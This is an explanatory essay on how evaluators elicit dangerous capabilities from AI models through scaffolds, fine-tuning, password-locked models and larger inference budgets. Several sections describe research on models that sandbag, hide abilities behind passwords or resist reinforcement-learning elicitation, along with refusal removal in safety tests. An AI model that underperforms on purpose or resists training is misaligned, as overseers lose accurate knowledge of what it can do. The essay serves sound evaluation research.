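All four agents found a password in a file system. Some also made a phone call through a web service, listed the most-read BBC articles or looked up a figure on Wikipedia. None finished any of the other eight tasks. When GPT-4-delegate tried to phish a student who had agreed to be the target, it researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of a university login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web host's site.

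The team could do only limited elicitation. It did not fine-tune GPT-4, and the pre-release version could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, compared with roughly 24,000 for the release version. When a model refused a task, a human overseer edited the reply, for example changing "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model continued from there. The phishing attempt needed ten such edits.

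Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. They would not say the same of near-future agents, partly because they expected scaffolds to improve quickly and fine-tuning to make agents much more competent, even if its purpose had nothing to do with autonomy. Their own results included some evidence that fine-tuning could do this. OpenAI had fine-tuned the release version of GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful, and it completed four tasks with nearly the same scaffold, compared with one for the earlier version. But three extra tasks in single runs is weak evidence, especially since the release version also had a longer context and the team had developed its browsing tool using one of those three tasks.

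### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured these effects on a larger scale. Its example protocol for dangerous capability tests includes a safety margin for abilities that later enhancements might unlock, so METR needed a rough idea of how wide that margin should be.

The experiment used 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing a broken server, building a small web service, and answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that often requires browsing the web or reading files. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that point, so the token budget probably did not limit them.

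METR built four scaffolds, which roughly retraced its own progress over the previous year:

- "Basic" offered only Bash and Python, and the model wrote its actions as plain text for the scaffold to interpret.
- "Chat" used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
- "All tools" added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision, along with adjusted prompts and a more robust agent.
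- "All tools + RM" added a reward model that chose each action.

METR first isolated the effect of OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) by keeping the basic scaffold and changing the version of GPT-4. The raw model, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release solved 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, calculated before rounding, which is about as much as its best scaffold gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

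METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. After considerable work, the most elaborate version reached 38%.

The reward model was the most unusual part of that work. At every step, GPT-4 proposed eight possible actions. A second copy of GPT-4, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, scored all eight, and the scaffold carried out the highest-scoring one. This helps when a model can generate a good action but doesn't reliably choose it. Unlike in a pass@k test, the agent has to commit to one action at each step, before the outcome of the task is known. The scaffold used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the reward model had to process everything too. Because the last scaffold includes this fine-tuned model, even the 8-point gain does not come from tools and prompts alone.

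The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus six points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain from scaffolding could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points, and a 16-point gain would have raised the success rate by half.

METR listed reasons to think its estimates were too high. It had chosen tasks in a difficulty range where these agents would differ, and it included some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at least once. It had also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so that model's 5% score was probably too low and the estimated gain from post-training too large.

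Other biases worked in the opposite direction. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weighted score, while cybersecurity made up 2%. OpenAI may have trained its models less thoroughly for dangerous tasks than for question answering and reasoning, which would leave testers more capability to elicit on the dangerous tasks. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without full access to the weights, and it skipped obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

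Two popular agents from outside METR, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent performed very poorly until METR gave it the basic agent's code for cutting off long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. METR explains that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse. METR could not use some more sophisticated published designs because they relied on the agent submitting several answers and getting feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

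METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for this. If they receive an unfinished version shortly before release, they may be measuring something closer to the 5% agent than the 30% one.

### o1-preview and o1: a scaffold that no longer fitted

Six months later, METR's scaffold work had a much clearer effect. OpenAI gave METR an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. The evaluation ended on 9 September, so it had less than a week with the model OpenAI was about to release.

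According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* of that month, o1-preview and o1-mini did worse than existing public models in METR's basic scaffold. They seemed to struggle with tools and feedback from the environment, but they were better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the scaffold so that they advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks.

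That comparison used an adapted scaffold for o1-preview and the ordinary one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is less unfair to Claude than it sounds, because METR found that the same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models. The old scaffold had suited the models METR built it for, and o1-preview was a different sort of model. However, METR did not spend a week looking for changes that would suit Claude, so Claude's score may also have been too low.

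METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. A small amount of work had already raised its score substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model.

The full o1 followed the same pattern. The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes METR's tests of an earlier checkpoint, which again seemed worse than a public model in the baseline scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step, o1 outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did about as well as humans who had two hours per attempt.

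Even then, METR judged about 70% of the failures to be "likely-spurious", meaning that something other than a lack of ability probably caused them. The model often failed to use the tools correctly, and METR did not know what tool format OpenAI had trained it to use. But the category is broad, and in METR's experience with earlier models, only about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort. At that rate, about a third of all o1's failures would be easy to fix.

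OpenAI rated both models low risk for autonomy based on its own tests, but its scores for o1-preview also rose. In September, it reported that the released version solved none of its college-level hacking challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones. In December, after updating its evaluation method, it reported that o1-preview solved 25% and 16%, respectively. The model had 12 attempts per task both times.

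### Restarting as a form of elicitation

METR also tested models on AI research tasks, which it developed into a benchmark called RE-Bench. The tasks have no single correct answer, and an agent's score rises as its solution improves. In one task, the agent has to build a language model without using division or exponentiation. In an October 2024 talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes of METR reported that the best of many 30-minute attempts beat one eight-hour run.

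The result makes sense if agents make quick early progress and then get stuck. Starting over lets an agent drop a bad approach that it might otherwise keep refining. Kinniment and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this in 2023, when more than half of one agent's failures ended in a repetitive loop. Taking the best attempt is also realistic here, since a researcher can often measure which of several programs runs fastest or makes the fewest errors.

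The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with Neev Parikh of METR, puts leading models of the time between the 10th and 40th percentile of human experts over eight hours. Taking the best of several runs raised their ranking significantly, though not to the level of the top experts. Testing each agent with a single eight-hour run, as one would test a human, would therefore have underestimated it.

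The best way to divide up the time changes as models improve. On PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, human experts had four times as long as the agents. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, considers this perhaps reasonable for April 2025, when the best models stopped making progress on the task after a few hours. But joelbkr thinks AI systems in more recent benchmark comparisons are probably under-elicited.

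### The argument that training now does most of the work

Early scaffolds compensated for models' weaknesses by prompting them to plan and check their work, and by putting their commands into a usable format. Developers now train much of this into the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many multi-step tasks with tools and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that has learned to plan, notice errors and try again should need only a simple loop around it. On this view, developers do most of the elicitation before testers see the model.

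This argument fits METR's 2024 experiment, in which OpenAI's post-training raised scores about three times as much as METR's scaffold work did. It also fits the AI Security Institute's finding that the advantage of the best scaffolds on software tasks peaked in late 2024.

But training could also make the scaffold matter more. A developer that trains a model inside its own coding agent may teach it habits that work best there, such as a particular way of editing files. An outside tester with a generic scaffold would then be testing the model in an unfamiliar setup, as METR probably did with o1. The two possibilities predict different results when testers run a model in its developer's agent.

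### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this directly. METR normally uses one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, one subagent gives strategic advice, several propose actions, several more rate them, and only the best-rated action goes ahead. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). Each company has optimised its product for its own models.

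Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the time horizon on many random resamples of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were about even. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so METR's own scaffold was probably slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

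The logs contain some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the results. Developers built these products for people who check in and correct them, which nobody did in these runs.

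METR also checked for problems that could have lowered the products' scores. It rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. METR thinks this model could plausibly do much better in Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

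METR compared each product with the stronger of its two scaffolds for that model, which in preliminary measurements was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. If METR had used only Triframe, it might have found that Claude Code helped. The statistical uncertainty in time horizons is also large enough to hide a moderate difference. In a reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher wrote that METR had also tested other published scaffolds, but that the real 50% time horizon of the newer Opus 4.6 was beyond what METR's tasks could accurately measure. Differences between scaffolds will be even harder to detect for models at that level.

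Agents with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared coding agents using the same models and found that their success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, while the tokens they used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, the less efficient agents could have run out of tokens, which would have widened the gap in scores.

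### Up to 28 points on GAIA

A controlled comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), suggests the opposite. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was the standard ReAct agent, the second had the same model take turns as planner, actor and rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting.

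Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. This table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1, and the middle column includes attempts that a fault in Anthropic's interface cut short:

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
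| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic's models behaved as Starace predicted on the easier questions, where the scaffold made little difference to the strongest model's score. But on the harder questions, the strongest model, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

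The effect of the scaffold structure was probably smaller than 28 points. The interface fault interrupted none of Opus's Level 2 runs with ReAct but about a fifth of those with the other two scaffolds. It tended to occur when the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's history to save space, which happens in long runs. Long runs probably involve hard questions, so excluding the interrupted runs makes the planning scaffolds look better. Counting all the interrupted runs as failures gives 14 points, but that is too harsh.

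The ReAct agent also had different tools: it used a web browser and had no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore reflect differences in both structure and tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and with Opus they outperformed ReAct by about the same amount. Structure did matter in some other cases. Gemini scored 86% on Level 2 when it planned everything first and 75% with the three roles, and planning first badly hurt Haiku on Level 1, where it scored 23%.

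Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A written plan may have partly replaced that reasoning, which would make planning scaffolds look more useful than they are in a test with reasoning on. METR's finding and Starace's are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because METR compared complete coding agents, while Starace's baseline lacked the reasoning that developers had trained the models to use.

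### The same model, with and without a gain

The best evidence on why these results differ involves Opus 4.5 and Claude Code again. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard had been testing every model with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, and they confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

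| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Fixing grading errors and removing one impossible task then raised the score from 78% to 95%, a gain unrelated to the scaffold. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists only one run for each Claude Code entry, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the 36-point gap between 42% and 78% is unlikely to be. Running the whole benchmark with Claude Code cost $87, compared with more than $150 for the runs in which Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

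The leaderboard team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed, low-level instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. METR's result favours the second explanation, since Opus 4.5 did just as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code. If the model needed Claude Code to show its ability, METR should have seen a gain too. However, METR used different tasks. Running its ReAct scaffold on CORE-Bench would do much to settle the question, but nobody has published such a run.

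A new scaffold can only recover failures that the old one caused. Suppose a model succeeds at a rate s, and the setup is to blame for a share f of its failures. Then the best that a perfect setup could achieve is

s + f(1 − s)

If a model scores 40% and the setup causes 70% of its failures, the ceiling is 82%. If the setup causes only 10%, the ceiling is 46%, and no amount of work on the scaffold will produce a dramatic result. The comparisons above give a minimum for f, since at least the failures that disappeared must have been the setup's fault:

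| Model and test | Earlier setup | Score before and after | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's 2024 tasks | Basic agent with Bash and Python | 30% to 38% | 11% |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent | 42% to 78% | 62% |
| Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | ReAct with other tools, reasoning off | 56% to 84% | 64% at most |

On Meta's buffer overflow tasks, where GPT-4 Turbo had to answer without running anything, Naptime removed all the failures.

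Calling a setup restrictive only because a later one did better would be circular. Some restrictions are visible in advance, such as a missing tool, disabled reasoning or a single turn without feedback. Others depend on the model. METR's baseline scaffold suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet well enough but held o1 back. CORE-Agent gave Opus 4.1 the best score on its leaderboard, but a few months later it limited Opus 4.5 to slightly more than half of what that model could do.

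## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting does not?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prompting and scaffolding, so it can bring out an ability that the tester has found no prompt for. It can also add an ability the model never had, and the tester can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

Testers fine-tune for three purposes, and each needs different access.

The simplest use of fine-tuning is to remove refusals, which produces a helpful-only model. An outside tester needs the weights, a fine-tuning service that permits this, or a helpful-only copy from the developer. Redwood Research points out that a helpful-only model is convenient because the same one can be used to test many capabilities.

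Testers can also train a model to work as an agent, as OpenAI did during GPT-4's post-training. This requires fine-tuning access and an environment where the model can practise.

The most demanding option is to train the model on the dangerous domain itself, for example on hacking challenges or laboratory protocols. Besides everything above, the tester needs specialised data, experts who can judge it and often a lot of computing power. Domain training is also the most likely of the three options to teach the model something new.

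### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt. A capability is hidden from a tester if the model possesses it but the tester knows no prompt that brings it out.

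This definition suits a model that people can use only through a chat window or an API. It leaves out abilities that anyone with the weights could produce with a little fine-tuning and then exploit.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell a hidden ability from a missing one by how much the model has to absorb from the training data. Before each training example, they count the bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. An answer that the model considered unlikely costs more bits. The model then trains on that example and moves to the next. Once training is over, they work out what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples, and subtract:

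excess description length = total bits for n training examples − n × average bits per new example after training

Suppose two models are fine-tuned on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. If one model's loss drops to 0.1 after a single example, its total loss is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, an excess of 0.9 bits over the 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits it would have had at its final loss throughout. If the other improves steadily, its total is about 55 bits and its excess about 45. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably needed the examples only to indicate which of its existing abilities the tester wanted.

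Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" The answer might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of answer the task requires. A task with many separate parts takes more examples to teach. If a model has to see each of 50 unfamiliar concepts at least once, and examples are drawn at random, it will need about 225 examples on average.

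These are toy models, but *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to real language models. It reports that when training elicits a capability, a few bits from one example are in many cases enough to unlock a large fraction of the model's best performance. The result depends on the training algorithm, however. Learning the answer format also causes a fast early improvement that has little to do with the capability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

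### Password-locked models

To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases, so they built password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains the password. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

For programming, they did this in four steps:

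1. They fine-tuned a capable model, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, to solve programming problems.
2. They had a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, attempt the same kind of problem.
3. They trained the DeepSeek model to give strong answers when the password surrounded the question and to imitate Pythia's poor answers otherwise.
4. They fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions written by GPT-4, without the password, and compared its score with its score when it did have the password.

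They repeated the experiment on three other tasks with similar pairs of models:

| Task | Problems | Result of training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | One demonstration often recovered most of the performance |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | One demonstration often recovered most of the performance |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Fast improvement, but never up to the level with the password |
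| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred demonstrations recovered most of the performance |

The multiple-choice task probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which contains less information than a whole worked solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on solutions from a weak model, Llama-7B, it did better than Llama-7B but stayed below its own full ability, however many solutions they added. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

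Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one locked subject usually also restored performance in the other locked subjects, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked helped little.

None of this proves that prompting would have failed. Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts, and they say their models are a poor test of prompting methods. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

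### Prompting and training in a sandbagging exercise

The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, later tested both approaches against locks designed to defeat them. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on CTFs, and its "password" was the indentation of the text that listed its tools. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, as distractions.

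The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train anything. It read transcripts, tried few-shot examples and sixteen other system prompts (some of them Bible verses), and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was also confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

Prompting raised Oak's CTF score by 8 percentage points, which led the team to suspect, correctly, that it was sandbagging. But models that weren't sandbagging often gained as much from a new prompt as those that were, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task. The team never found a principled way to tell the two apart.

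Training worked far better than prompting. The blue team trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution by a Claude model, which raised its score above the password-unlocked level. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's CTFs, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game and raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

The password raised Oak's CTF score by only 13 points, so the training added more than the lock had hidden. Some of the extra gain may be new skill, or general agent habits learned from the demonstration. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score would also have inflated the result. Tic-tac-toe was a clearer case of teaching, with most models rising to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

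These side effects make sandbagging harder to detect. Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because a model that wasn't sandbagging also improved. The side effects matter less to a tester who wants a worst-case score and doesn't need to know why the earlier score was low.

The results depend heavily on the kind of training, though. Training against refusals recovered nothing from either sandbagger, so a helpful-only model can still be sandbagging. Training on demonstrations of other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with Oak. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the kind of task they are testing.

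### When nobody can write a demonstration

Sometimes a tester can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for this case. In one version, which ran for 50 rounds, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that the model happens to produce, and the Pythia model that the locked model was imitating almost never reached a correct answer.

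Jang and colleagues tested this weakness by training reasoning models to follow strategies for underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then trying to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces whatever the higher-scoring attempts did. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, so a model that reliably avoids good answers can remain unchanged.

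The locked models resisted elicitation and still performed normally on related tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored the missing abilities. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could also detect the resistance.

The researchers put this resistance in deliberately, so it doesn't show that any existing model would resist on its own. They found that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about it, but the models mostly lacked the tendency to act on such a plan.

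### Five ways to improve a cyber agent for $36

An attacker can improve a hacking agent more easily, because success is easy to recognise. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an attacker could improve an agent with less than $36 of computing time (8 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip).

The Princeton-led team used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing CTF scaffold. They split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing, and compared five methods:

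| Method | What changes | What 8 GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing; the agent starts again | Up to 33 attempts of 20 turns |
| More turns | The agent may work for longer | 5 attempts of 50 turns |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its last failure and writes advice for the next attempt | Up to 15 rounds |
| Self-training | The model trains on its own successes | One training run, then up to 3 attempts |
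| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites part of its scaffold's code | A few redesigns, then up to 3 attempts |

Prompt refinement produced the largest gain. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt, and prompt refinement raised that by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. Some of the gain comes from having more attempts, but prompt refinement also beat repeated sampling, so the advice itself was useful.

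Fine-tuning was therefore not the best use of this budget. Self-training took 7.1 of the 8 hours, most of it before the agent had tried a single test task. But methods that rely on retrying need a target that the attacker can reset, such as a program they are analysing on their own machine. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords may allow only one real attempt, so any improvement has to come beforehand.

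In the self-training experiment, the agent solved 33 of the development tasks in one run, and the team fine-tuned the model on the records of those successes. After five passes over this data, the model did better on the unseen test tasks at every number of attempts. After ten passes, its solutions were less varied, and it scored higher on the development tasks with a single attempt but solved fewer of them with many attempts.

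When a model trains on solutions written by GPT-4, as in the password-lock experiments, it might learn a technique it could never have found itself. Wei and colleagues ruled out such help. They even removed the hints that an earlier self-training method gives the model on problems it failed. The model trained only on its own actions, and the only outside information was whether the flag was correct. This makes it much more likely that training elicited an existing ability. It also makes the source of the risk clear, whereas if a stronger model or an expert had helped, some of the risk would have come from them.

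### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this process, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and might spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

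First, a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero. When the tuning was mild, this did not harm general ability.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and internal datasets. It also made a set of laboratory protocols into which another of its models, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' 20%. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols, the fine-tuned model remained below the expert score of 54% despite the extra data.

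Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. After training on 264 easier CTFs, it did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training on solutions from a forerunner of o3, and having the model choose among several actions at each step. None of these extra methods added more than four points.

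OpenAI's much larger effort achieved less than Princeton did with $36, but the two started from different baselines. OpenAI's CTF scores already allowed for 12 attempts, while Princeton's baseline allowed one. OpenAI also used a different model, gpt-oss, which it had trained extensively as an agent before the test began, so there was probably less left to elicit. The model's remaining failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and CTF training did little to fix them.

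The fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, lower on the rest, and no better in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either domain. The researchers also judged that the release would add little to what existing open-weight models could do. They underestimated those models by not fine-tuning them, so the comparison, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss would add.

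The test may have underestimated gpt-oss as well. Its scaffolds were simple, its cyber training data included no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. As an indirect check on the effect of the filtering, OpenAI gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on about twice as much biology data. It did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests.

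METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved what METR published. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations, including more training data resembling ProtocolQA and separate results for the model with only its refusals removed. OpenAI did not publish the scores that would count as "High". It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much more elicitation would have changed the verdict.

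### Are locked models too easy to unlock?

Greenblatt and colleagues raise the main objection to their own password-lock experiments. More training may easily remove a lock that training created, while abilities hidden for natural reasons may be harder to recover. A locked model can follow one simple rule about a password, whereas a natural gap may depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

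They tested part of this objection on a toy problem, in which a very small model, with 18 million parameters, had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some copies learned the task before acquiring the lock. Others learned everything with the lock in place, so there was no unlocked version to return to. The second group took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still a small number. The objection is therefore partly right, at least for a model of that size.

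*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* provides some evidence from models without artificial locks, too. It reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. So small changes to a model can also bring out natural abilities. But this experiment uses fine-tuning to measure the gap, and therefore can't reveal an ability that fine-tuning misses.

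Taylor and colleagues warn that their successes may not carry over to a model that sandbags because of its own goals. Such a model might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about its strategy and might do so in writing. Its capabilities might also be harder to elicit if it adapted to the tester's methods.

The hardest problem is obtaining good demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning unlocked these models because someone could supply a good solution, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect it to be less reliable once hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. In most of these experiments, a more capable model could write the examples instead. A developer testing its strongest model doesn't have a more capable one, and may have to use reinforcement learning, which Jang and colleagues' models could resist.

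## How much does a larger inference budget change the result?

Fine-tuning requires training data and either the weights or the developer's help, but anyone with money can let a model work for longer. For years, testers had little reason to pay for this. GPT-4 solved no InterCode-CTF tasks after its fourth turn, METR's 2024 scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, and the joint exercise by national institutes gained almost nothing by doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly, so with a larger budget they mostly continued to fail in the same ways. Larger budgets began to improve results with the models released around November 2025, at least for hacking.

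### Serial budget, parallel budget and compaction

Testers can use an inference budget serially, for one long attempt in which the agent can explore, notice an error and go back, or in parallel, for many separate attempts that each start from scratch. With parallel attempts, they usually count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds (the pass@k measure). For example, they could use 50 million tokens for one attempt of 50 million or 25 attempts of 2 million.

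A long attempt soon fills the context window, which holds only 200,000 tokens in some recent models. Context compaction lets the attempt continue. When the history grows too long, the scaffold has the model summarise its earlier work and replaces the old turns with the summary. The summary may omit something that matters later, such as a password the agent found hours earlier. But without compaction or a similar method, an agent given a limit of 50 million tokens could not use most of them.

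An agent also uses up 50 million tokens faster than one might expect, because the total usually includes what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the agent rereads its history at every turn. With 100,000 tokens of history, 50 million tokens is enough for about 500 turns.

### The March 2026 study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each ran some of their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or a similar method. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but they gained less. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50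 million tokens.

Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. To show what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A budget 25 times as large is about 4.64 doublings, so the gain per doubling is

(30 − 5) / log₂(50 / 2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

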